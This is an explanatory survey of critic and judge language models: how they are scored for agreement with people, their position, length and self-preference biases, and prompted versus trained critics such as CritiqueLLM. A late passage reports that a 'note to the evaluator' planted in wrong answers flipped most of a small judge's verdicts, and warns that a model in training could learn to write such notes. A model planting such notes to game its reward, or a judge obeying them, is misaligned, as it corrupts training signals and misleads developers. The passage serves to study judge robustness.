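# Training general-purpose critic models, and the limits of prompting commercial models as critics

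## What critic models do and how they are tested

A critic model is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it, then writes a critique of what is good or bad about the answer, usually with a score or a verdict. Researchers turned to such models because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, miss fluency, logical coherence and much else, as Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field. In 2023 and 2024 most researchers got their critiques by prompting GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Many then trained critics of their own. Researchers still disagree about which approach works better, partly because they want critics to do different things and test them in different ways.

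*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained to find faults in computer code. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path only if the file is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer checks whether the file's full path starts with the text `/safedir`. This looks right but is unsafe, because the path `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` also starts with that text. CriticGPT's critique identifies the faulty check and explains that a directory with a similar name or a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) can get around it. It then recommends `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole directory names. This fix is incomplete because that function does not follow links either, but the critique still shows a programmer where the fault is and how to start repairing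 it.

A vague critique of the same answer might read, "The code is readable and handles the main case, but its security could be improved." This is accurate, but it would fit thousands of other programs equally well and doesn't help anyone tell this answer from one whose check is sound. *CRITIQUELLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes such vagueness as a common failing of the critics that researchers had trained up to then.

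A critique can also name faults that are not there. McAleese and colleagues asked human reviewers to rate each critique from 1 to 7 on several features, including whether it covered all the serious problems, whether it caught a particular known bug, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Longer critiques tended to catch more of the real bugs but also to include more invented ones, a tradeoff that a single quality rating would have hidden.

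### The forms an evaluation can take

In pointwise grading, the critic scores one answer at a time. In pairwise comparison, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the instructions allow it. The two methods can give conflicting results. Li and colleagues point out that a model may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not pick the first when comparing them directly. It may also pick A over B and B over C, but not A over C.

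Either form can be reference-free, meaning the critic has no example of a good answer to compare against. This is harder but often more realistic, since people mostly want critiques of answers to questions that nobody has answered well yet. The evaluation dimension is the quality being judged, such as factual accuracy, safety or clarity. The choice of dimension can change the score greatly. For example, the file-opening function above might deserve a high mark for clarity and a very low one for security.

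Many applications need only the score or the verdict, and a model used only to produce one of these is called a judge. Every critic can serve as a judge, but some judges write no critique.

Developers rank systems by having a judge compare their answers to a few hundred questions, then turning the verdicts into win rates. Judges and critics also supply a training signal. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual method for open-ended tasks, in which a judge checks an answer against each explicit criterion in a rubric, and the results combine into one number that serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. A written critique carries more information than this number, but Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars* that some training algorithms cannot use it without further processing.

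The remaining use is to help human reviewers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained for its Codex programming system. Inside the company, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of its comments. The team wanted comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

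For a reviewer that people consult all day, the last two terms are large, so the team accepted missing some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. A checker that runs only during training has the opposite priorities. No person has to read its output, so it can be over-sensitive, and it may have extra information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that one model should not do both jobs. A "general" critic therefore has to handle different purposes as well as different subjects.

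### Agreement with people

The plainest test of a judge is to count how often its verdict matches a person's. The count needs a correction, because two raters who ignored the answers altogether would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa supplies one:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If both raters use each of two labels half the time, p_e is 0.5, and agreement on 85 per cent of the items gives a kappa of 0.70.

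Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a much larger drop. They tested 21 prompted judges, which are general models instructed to judge but not trained to. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with verdicts from human experts, raw agreement was 85 per cent but kappa was only about 0.48. Correcting for chance can hardly account for the whole gap. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called ties, while the kappa seems to include them, so poor handling of ties is probably part of the explanation. A figure of 85 per cent agreement means little unless the reader knows which items and labels went into it.

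### Swapping the order

Many judges favour whichever answer appears in a particular position. Researchers check for this by showing each pair twice, the second time in reverse order. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds the check into its main measure, consistent accuracy, which is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. This measure is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. A judge that guessed at random would have an accuracy of 50 per cent and a consistent accuracy of 25 per cent, while one that always picked the first answer would have 50 per cent and zero.

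That second judge would also give the same verdicts on every run, so testing repeatability cannot replace the swap. Norman and colleagues found two real judges of roughly this kind, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement across repeated runs, and both clearly favoured one position.

Published rates of order-dependence vary widely with the set-up. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges choose between summaries of the same news article, all cut to about the same length. Reversing the order changed 24 per cent of the most consistent judge's verdicts and 53 per cent of the least consistent judge's. The test was severe because the summaries were close to paraphrases of each other and the judges could not declare a tie. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes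 the Ranking*, allowed ties and used ordinary chatbot answers. Their five judges gave the same result in both orders for 78 to 89 per cent of pairs.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Ke and colleagues report GPT-4's consistency and its agreement with human labels on AlignBench, a set of instruction-following tasks with human scores. Without reference answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 85 per cent of pairs, and gave a consistent verdict that matched the human label for 70 per cent of all pairs. Its verdict was therefore consistent but different from the human label for about 15 per cent of pairs.

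### Single answers and whole systems

Researchers usually report how pointwise scores correlate with human scores, and they can calculate the correlation at two levels. Ke and colleagues calculated both on the same 3,200 AlignBench answers, 400 from each of eight models. For the text-level correlation, they correlated the critic's scores with the human scores across the answers to each instruction, then averaged the results over all instructions. For the system-level correlation, they averaged each model's scores first, then correlated the critic's eight averages with the eight human averages. GPT-4, acting as the critic without reference answers, reached 0.523 at text level and 0.997 at system level.

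The scores behind the two figures are the same. The difference comes from averaging, and a little arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a critic's score for a single answer is typically off by 2 points on a 10-point scale, and that the errors are independent of one another. If one averages the scores of 400 answers, the typical error of the average is

2 / √400 = 2 / 20 = 0.1 points.

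Suppose two models' answers differ in true quality by half a point. When the critic scores one answer from each on a single question, it ranks them correctly about 57 per cent of the time, assuming its errors follow a normal distribution. When its scores are averaged over 400 questions, it ranks the two models correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A critic can therefore have a near-perfect system-level correlation even if its individual judgments are barely better than chance.

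Using many questions to make up for a critic's errors works less well when the systems are close in quality. If the true difference between two systems is a tenth of a point instead of half a point, the critic ranks them correctly only about three times in four, even after 400 questions. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which deals with judges for search results, points out that practitioners often compare a few strong systems or slight variants of one system, and leaves open whether judges are sensitive enough for that. A correlation over eight models of very different ability does not answer that question.

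The other limit is the assumption of independence. Errors that share a cause do not cancel. If a critic gives one point too many to every long answer, a model that always writes at length keeps the whole point, however many answers one averages. Weaker links between errors also matter. For n errors of typical size σ, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the average is

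σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

When ρ is only 0.05, the average of 400 answers is typically off by about 0.46 points, more than four times as much as if the errors were independent. Adding more answers barely reduces this error.

Han and Kim had five current hosted judges from three providers re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two unnamed systems. (Users reach a hosted model through a provider's interface without holding its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.) Every judge had low agreement with the individual votes, with a median kappa of 0.22. Han and Kim also compared each judge's ranking of the nine systems with the human ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and falls as more pairs of systems change places. Tau was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which corresponds to 2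 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna, which corresponds to 15. Averaging compensated for the noise in the first two judges' verdicts, but it could not correct Luna's systematic differences from the voters. On 16 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, Luna's verdicts did not reliably match that preference at any sample size that Han and Kim tried.

Adding judges from other companies would cancel such errors only if, here too, the errors were independent. The evidence is hard to interpret but suggests they may not be. When three low-cost judges from different providers each picked a winner, all three disagreed with the human vote in 15.8 per cent of cases, compared with the 3.5 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The judges may share a bias, but each comparison had only one human voter, and an unusual vote would make every competent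 judge appear wrong at once. Han and Kim could not separate the two explanations.

Which level to look at depends on how the critic is used. A noisy critic can be good enough for ranking models, because averaging over many scores reduces the noise, provided that the noise is independent and the models are not too close in quality. A programmer who reads one critique of one answer gets no benefit from averaging. Training is in between. It uses many scores, but each one applies to a particular answer, and the model being trained learns from any systematic error in them.

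### The claim at issue

Huang, Wang and colleagues describe weaknesses in both trained and prompted critics in their December 2024 position paper, *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*. They write that it is hard to train a general critic that works across different tasks, topics and evaluation dimensions. Prompting GPT-4 covers a wide range of tasks, but it has "high cost, low stability, and low reproducibility", and the quality of the results depends largely on the ability of the underlying model. Training a specialised critic had become the common way to avoid the cost, the instability and the risk of leaking data to a commercial service, but the trained critics still generalised poorly and hallucinated.

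The critic is one of three parts in the authors' scheme for superalignment, their term for aligning models that are more capable than the people who supervise them. An attacker model writes queries that a learner model is likely to answer badly, and the critic explains what is good or bad about each answer. The learner improves from those explanations, and human experts step in only where necessary.

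Huang and colleagues report no experiments of their own to support the paragraph. The paragraph is also not independent of earlier work on trained critics. Three of them (Minlie Huang, Pei Ke and Jie Tang) also worked on CritiqueLLM, a critic trained on evaluations written by GPT-4, and the CritiqueLLM paper had already listed the same risks in commercial services. The claim is best read as a summary of what one experienced group believed at the end of 2024, and each part of it needs its own evidence.

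It also conflates where a model runs with whether anyone trained it to judge, though a user can choose these separately. A model can run on a provider's servers or from weights that the user holds. In 2023 the two choices seemed linked because the only models that judged well without being trained to were hosted ones. Today there are examples of all four combinations.

| | Prompted, no training for judging | Trained for judging or for giving verdicts |
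|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model** | GPT-4 in the early work; GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Han and Kim's study | OpenAI's Codex code reviewer; Jev (verdicts only) |
| **Open-weight model** | GPT-OSS-120b in the study by Zarei and colleagues | CritiqueLLM; Kev-4B (verdicts only) |

Jev and Kev-4B belong to a new family of "decision models", which Subramanian (2026) tests as judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev*. They answer yes-or-no, multiple-choice and rating questions about a text by giving probabilities, and they generate no prose. They are judges rather than critics, and their makers trained them to make decisions in general, so they fit the right-hand column a little loosely.

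The table helps to sort the complaints. Unannounced model changes and the exposure of private data come from hosting, so they apply to a trained hosted critic as much as to a prompted one. Poor generalisation is a complaint about training. Dependence on the base model affects all four cells, because a trained critic starts from a base model too. A prompted open-weight model, the cell that the 2024 paragraph omits, avoids the hosting problems without any training, as long as the user runs it on their own machines.

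Researchers take three positions on these choices. Some favor prompting the strongest general model available and putting the effort into the instructions. Others would have a strong model write many critiques and train a smaller critic to produce similar ones. A more recent group trains the critic on outcomes, rewarding it when its verdict matches a known correct one, without prescribing how it gets there. In practice, the two training methods overlap. In the recipes that Singh and colleagues describe, developers who start from a stronger model's explanations also use the known verdicts to separate explanations that reached the right answer from those that did not.

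## The case for prompting a strong general model

A strong general model can already follow a rubric, write in a required format and work in many languages, so a user who wants to judge a new quality only has to describe it. A team can switch from scoring code for clarity to scoring it for security by changing a few sentences of the prompt, without collecting example critiques or paying for a training run. When a better model comes out, the team can reuse the prompt, whereas someone who trained a critic has to train again to benefit from a better base model.

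### How a prompted judge works

A prompt for the file-opening example might look like this:

```
You are an experienced reviewer of code written by AI systems.
Judge only whether the answer is secure.
Ignore its style and length.
```

Task: {task}
Answer: {answer}
Reference solution, if there is one: {reference}

List each security fault you find and quote the line it is on.
If you find none, write "No faults found".
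Then give a score from 1 (easy to break) to 5 (no known way to break it).
End with a line of the form "Score: 3".
```

A program fills in the braces and reads the score from the last line, so the format has to be strict. The role sets what kind of reader the model imitates, but the criterion usually matters more. On financial modelling tasks, *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a detailed rubric raised a judge's correlation with human graders from 0.20 to 0.62, though the judge still gave AI-written work higher marks than people did.

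The reference solution is optional, but it can keep the critic from accepting wrong answers to problems it can solve. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, the answers misled it into accepting a wrong one as correct, even though it could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then pasting that solution into the prompt as a reference, cut them to 3.

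The prompt asks for faults before the score because a language model writes in order, so the score can draw only on reasons already written. Those reasons also serve as the critique. The early tests showed that they may not improve the score.

### The early evidence

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and an answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent agreement between two humans.

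Those two figures leave out ties, including pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict after the swap. For answers to the first part of each question, leaving out ties removed 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 per cent of the time and people agreed with each other 63 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 33 per cent. For the second part, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 per cent of the time and people agreed with each other 67 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was therefore about as close to a person as another person was, on questions where people often disagreed. That is a good result for a judge made from one page of instructions, but it doesn't make GPT-4 a better judge than a human.

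Some later comparisons flatter the judge in another way. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested current models on summaries of code and descriptions of code changes, warns against scoring a judge on the pooled label of several people who disagree. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose each person independently matches the group's view on 90 per cent of two-way choices. Two people then agree with each other on

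0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

of the choices. A judge exactly as good as either of them, scored on the group's view, gets 0.90 and appears to beat them.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, avoided much of this trouble by choosing pairs with a clear right answer. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In 319 of them, the adversarial set, the wrong answer tends to look better. For the largest group of these, the team took an instruction and found a similar one that asked for something different. The right answer was a weak model's reply to the original instruction, and the wrong answer was a more polished reply to the similar one. The team then dropped the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right and checked the rest by hand. On a sample of 80 pairs from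 the whole benchmark, two experts agreed 94 per cent of the time.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 73 per cent of the adversarial set. Adding a few general rules, such as putting the instruction ahead of everything else, raised this to 81 per cent. The best prompt also had GPT-4 write criteria for each question and its own answer for comparison. It reached 83 per cent, still well short of the experts' 95. Adding a short explanation before the verdict to the prompt with general rules lowered accuracy from 81 per cent to 77. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations often favoured the better-looking answer. Reasoning seems to help on problems that have to be worked out, as in the maths test, but can hurt when it only puts a first impression into words.

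### The models of 2026

The relevant general models are now newer than GPT-4, and in November 2026 Subramanian tested some of them on LLMBar, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. In RewardBench 2, the judge picks the best of four answers.

| Accuracy, per cent | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
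| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1 | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The LLMBar column covers all 419 pairs, so it isn't directly comparable with the adversarial scores above. GPT-4's published results average about 76 per cent with the plain prompt and 87 per cent with the best one, counting every pair equally. With the best prompt, GPT-4 scored roughly the same as GPT-5.6 does without reasoning, although the two studies worded their prompts differently. Opus 5.5's score is now within a few points of the rate at which the experts agree with each other.

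The gain is larger where the judge has to check facts or logic. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues measured 67 per cent raw agreement for GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Scores differ much less on MT-Bench, where kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 across all 21 judges, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. An old benchmark of people's preferences can therefore make a weak judge look nearly as good as a strong one. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

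Good criteria help current models too. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) had GPT-5.5 decide whether an AI agent had met each item of a rubric, and its decisions matched a human's on 96 per cent of 941 items, with a kappa of about 0.90. Results are far worse where experts cannot easily write down what they are looking for. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human expert. The weakest of the leading models tested scored about 41 per cent, no better than chance.

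Nearly all of this evidence concerns verdicts. Subramanian's judges returned only a choice and a probability, so their scores don't show whether the same models would write useful critiques. A judge can pick the right answer and still explain poorly what is wrong with the other one.

### Biases and the usual repairs

Telling a model to judge fairly is not enough to make its verdicts consistent. The standard MT-Bench prompt instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, but when Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, it changed its verdict in 35 per cent of cases after they swapped the order. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did so more often.

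Newer models don't always have less position bias. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far its rate of choosing the first answer departed from 50%. The departure was 0.4 percentage points for Opus 4.6 but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, almost twice GPT-4o's 4.5. The usual fix is to judge both orders and count any contradiction as a tie. This removes the advantage of position, but it requires a second call and leaves the user without a verdict on the pairs that are hard for the judge.

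Length bias has shrunk, but how much depends on the test. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers containing lists by adding reworded copies of the list items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9 per cent of the time. Among Norman's 21 judges, the difference in length between answers had almost no correlation with the verdict. But a correlation over ordinary pairs is weak evidence of how judges handle pairs in which the longer answer is wrong. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers, Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11 points of accuracy when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one.

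Length and polish can influence an overall score without anyone noticing, so many developers use a separate call for each criterion. A narrow question, such as whether the answer names the correct court, gives style less room to matter. It also shows the user which criterion the answer failed. The danger is that small errors add up. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) passes an answer only if it meets every item in its rubric. If a judge wrongly rejects 3 per cent of items, and its errors are independent, a flawless answer to a 20-item rubric passes with probability

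0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

For this reason the benchmark's developers chose GPT-5.4 as their judge over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini agreed slightly more with experts, but it wrongly rejected items about three times as often as it wrongly accepted them, while GPT-5.4's errors were more evenly balanced.

The evidence on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is more mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 per cent higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 25 per cent higher, but they could not establish a bias from their data. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found a clearer case in a test in which current models made the same blind comparisons as clinical specialists. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ranking of the systems correlated negatively with the specialists', with an average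 Kendall's tau of −0.20. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 0.27 and 0.47.

*Legal Research Bench* reports no leniency of this kind, because each judge agreed least with experts about models from its own provider. That argument is weak, since a judge that was too lenient toward those models would also disagree with experts about them. One would need to know whether the judges' errors favored the models.

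The obvious fix is to use judges from several companies. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had three small judge models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, regrade the answers that models from the same three companies gave to 615 business questions. The choice of judge did not significantly change how the models compared. Using several judges is a useful check on a ranking, but judges can agree and still be wrong. As the previous section noted, Han and Kim's three judges were all wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the rubrics for a panel of five judges without using human labels. The judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with people did not increase.

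### Looking for contradictions without human labels

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, test judges without asking people which answer is better. Their test, Sage, looks for preferences that cannot all be true. It has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. Let y_ij be 1 if the judge prefers answer i when it comes first and answer j second, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge always has y_ij = −y_ji. Sage's first measure is the share of pairs that break this rule:

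IPI = (number of pairs with y_ij ≠ −y_ji) / 15.

The other measure, TOV, is the minimum number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. It is meant to detect circular preferences.

The easy version of Sage uses answers from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are close in quality, much as they are when a judge compares several attempts by a model in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 general models tested. Its judgments contradicted each other on 7 per cent of the easy pairs and 25 per cent of the hard ones. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 14 and 44 per cent.

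Most of the contradictions come from the order in which the answers are presented. A ranking gives the same result whichever answer comes first, so each inconsistent pair needs at least one change to fit a ranking, and TOV must be at least 15 × IPI. On the hard version, this minimum is 3.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its TOV was 4.08. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures are 6.54 and 6.70. These small differences leave little room for circular preferences, although some may be hidden because an inconsistent pair can be changed in whichever direction fits the ranking.

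Feng and colleagues suggest that judges contradict themselves because they change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, which lowered IPI by 16 per cent and TOV by 11 per cent. This takes little extra work and seems worth doing. But most of the contradictions remained, and changing criteria between pairs cannot easily explain why a verdict flips when the same two answers swap places.

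Other fixes helped less or were harmful. A panel of three strong judges was only 2 per cent less inconsistent on the hard version than its best member. Debate among several copies of one model usually made the results worse. For example, it raised the IPI of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 0.39 to 0.65 on the hard version.

Sage does not measure whether a consistent judge is right. A judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on both measures, and so would one that always chose the longer answer. Real models do not seem to behave this way, since their Sage scores rose with their error rates on labelled benchmarks, with rank correlations of about 0.8 on LLMBar's adversarial set and 0.9 on RewardBench 2.

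Feng and colleagues also argue that human labels are a poor standard, because 20 graduate-level annotators had an IPI of 0.33 on a sample of the hard questions. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the human figure measures how often two people disagree, rather than how often one judge's answers are inconsistent, as the model's figure does.

### Prompting a model on one's own machines

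The case for prompting also applies to open-weight models. A user can give one the same instructions and run it locally, which avoids the problems of a hosted model, but it is unclear how much judging ability the user gives up.

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tests this on professional writing tasks such as summarising a court case or drafting a clinical note. Experts designed or checked a rubric for each task. For each rubric item, such as the remedy a plaintiff sought, one model extracts the relevant content from an answer, and a judge decides whether it matches the content of a human-written reference. The team used GPT-4o as the judge, then repeated the work with open-weight models on ten of the tasks.

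The best single replacement was Qwen2.5-72B, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with GPT-4o's. The correlation was close to 1 on short chemistry and biology tasks but 0.70 on the hardest legal task, writing a statement of facts from long court transcripts. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.65 and fell to 0.14 on that legal task. Averaging the scores of three large open-weight models raised the average correlation only slightly and did not help on the legal task.

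Ruan and colleagues treated GPT-4o's scores as correct, so the test measures how closely a model agrees with GPT-4o, not how accurate it is. A judge better than GPT-4o would lose marks for avoiding its mistakes. The task is also easier than most judging tasks, because judges have a reference and check one narrow item at a time.

Newer open-weight models make the comparison with GPT-4o seem outdated. In Norman and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, GPT-oss 120B reached 85 per cent raw agreement, compared with 67 per cent for GPT-4o and 81 per cent for GPT-5.4, a hosted model from March 2026. Subramanian got a similar result from Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. With reasoning, it scored 84 per cent on JudgeBench and 85 per cent on both LLMBar and RewardBench 2, close to GPT-5.6 without reasoning. However, it took about two minutes for a typical judgment, and Subramanian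 tested it with the responses in only one order. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B scored 66 per cent on JudgeBench.

The small model was also easy to manipulate. Subramanian added a "note to the evaluator" to the wrong answer in each pair. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B reversed 77 per cent of its correct verdicts, compared with at most 2.3 per cent for the hosted general models. This weakness may do little harm when a team grades its own documents. It is much more serious when the judge supplies the reward in training, because the model being trained will learn to write such notes if it happens to produce one.

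## The case for training a critic on a stronger model's critiques

In 2023 the best hosted models judged answers well but cost money on every call, while the open-weight models that a university lab could run judged poorly. To get good judgments without paying for each one, a team can pay once for a strong model's critiques of several thousand answers, train a small model to write similar critiques, and use the small model for all later evaluation. Nobody outside the team can change that model or see the answers it judges. This approach assumes that the strong model's provider permits this use of its outputs.

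It also assumes that a small model often has enough knowledge to judge an answer but judges badly for other reasons. The model may apply the wrong criteria, use the scale inconsistently or ignore the required format, and a few thousand good examples can correct all of these problems. Examples are much less likely to supply missing knowledge or reasoning ability. A critic trained this way should therefore do best when it is also given the correct answer, and most of the results fit this.

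### The general recipe

A team first collects the kinds of questions whose answers it wants to judge. Several models of different ability answer them, so the critic sees poor and mediocre answers as well as good ones. The strong model, usually called the teacher, writes a critique and a score for each answer, and the team discards critiques that look unreliable. Finally, the team fine-tunes a smaller existing model, the student, by continuing its training on the remaining examples.

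Write x for everything the critic reads (the question, the answer and perhaps a reference answer or criteria) and c for the teacher's critique. With N examples, training adjusts the student's weights θ to minimise the negative log-likelihood:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(cᵢ | xᵢ)

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it, and the probability of a whole critique is the product of these probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each token to which the student gave a low probability contributes its own correction. The score is only one or two of these tokens, so a student can lower its loss a good deal by learning the teacher's phrasing without getting better at judging.

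Ke and colleagues print this loss without the logarithm in their CritiqueLLM paper, almost certainly by mistake. If the student gives each token of a 300-token critique a probability of one half, the whole critique has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so without the logarithm, training would hardly change the weights.

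The first critics of this kind appeared in 2023. PandaLM chose the better of two answers. JudgeLM and Auto-J could also grade single answers, and Auto-J's developers trained it on each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. Most of these early critics learned from GPT-4's replies to direct prompts. Ke and colleagues linked direct prompting to the vague critiques described earlier, a problem that was worst when the critic had no reference answer.

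### CritiqueLLM's training data

Ke and colleagues observed that GPT-4 writes more informative critiques when it can see a good reference answer. So their method, Eval-Instruct, collects critiques written with a reference, then has GPT-4 rewrite them for the harder settings.

They took public questions of ten types, including mathematics, role play and writing, and had ChatGPT produce more like them. Ten models of varying quality answered the questions. For each question, a person checked GPT-4's answer, corrected it where necessary, and used it as the reference. GPT-4 was then given the reference and graded the other answers, which produced about 12,100 critiques of single answers.

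Two prompts are used to turn these critiques into the other types. The comparison prompt gives GPT-4 two answers with their critiques and asks which answer is better. GPT-4 has to follow the scores when they are far apart, unless one of the critiques contains an obvious error, but it can depart from them when they are close. The removal prompt asks GPT-4 to rewrite a critique to hide that a reference existed, while keeping the details that came from it. GPT-4 may change the score only if it finds a serious mistake.

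The order of the two prompts is a free choice, so there are two paths from a graded answer to a comparison without a reference. The file-opening task from the first section can illustrate both. Suppose the reference resolves symbolic links and then compares whole directory names. Answer A checks only whether the path starts with `/safedir`. Answer B compares whole directory names but does not resolve links. GPT-4's first critiques might read:

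- **A:** "Unlike the reference, this answer compares only the start of the path, so `/safedir_old` passes. Score: 3."
- **B:** "Like the reference, this answer compares whole directory names, but it leaves out the reference's step of resolving links. Score: 6."

| | Path 1: compare, then remove the reference | Path 2: remove the reference, then compare |
|---|---|---|
| After one rewrite | "B is better. Both omit the reference's step of resolving links, but A also accepts `/safedir_old`." | A: "Compares only the start of the path, so `/safedir_old` passes. Score: 3." B: "Compares whole directory names but does not resolve links. Score: 6." |
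| After two rewrites | "B is better. Neither resolves links, but A also accepts `/safedir_old`." | "B is better. It rejects `/safedir_old`, which A accepts, though a link could still get around it." |

The student can also train on the intermediate texts. Path 1 produces comparisons with a reference, and path 2 produces grades without one, so the student can practise all four settings.

Both paths favour B here, so both final critiques go into the training set. If one had favoured A or ended in a tie, Ke and colleagues would have dropped the pair. This check removed 7.7 per cent of the data, which they take as a sign of acceptable quality. The low figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paths are not independent. Both start from the same two critiques, and they prompt GPT-4 to follow large score differences in the comparison. If GPT-4 had initially missed the `/safedir_old` problem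 and given A a 9, both paths would probably have favoured A. The check can catch errors introduced during rewriting, but not many of those already in the initial critiques.

The removal step produces confident, specific critiques whose details came from a reference the student does not see. A student that cannot work out those details may learn to make equally specific claims without grounds for them.

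### How close the student came

Ke and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on about 36,000 examples. They correlated its scores with human scores on AlignBench, the previously described set of 3,200 answers from eight models.

| Correlation with human scores | Text level, with reference | Text level, without | System level, with reference | System level, without |
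|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B, prompted | 0.223 | 0.159 | 0.790 | 0.544 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 0.443 | 0.292 | 0.955 | 0.778 |
| CritiqueLLM | 0.555 | 0.366 | 0.995 | 0.954 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.629 | 0.523 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Training more than doubled the small model's text-level correlation, both with and without a reference, and lifted it well above ChatGPT's. With a reference, CritiqueLLM reached 88 per cent of GPT-4's correlation. Without one it reached 70 per cent, although Ke and colleagues had designed the rewriting steps largely to help when there was no reference. The reference seems to make up for an ability that GPT-4 has and the small model could not learn from examples, presumably working out what a good answer would contain.

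The near-equal system-level figures are less impressive because averaging hundreds of scores hides most of a critic's errors. Even Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model not trained to judge, reached 0.972 with references. CritiqueLLM is a reasonable substitute for GPT-4 for ranking eight models of very different quality, but it is noticeably worse at judging a single answer.

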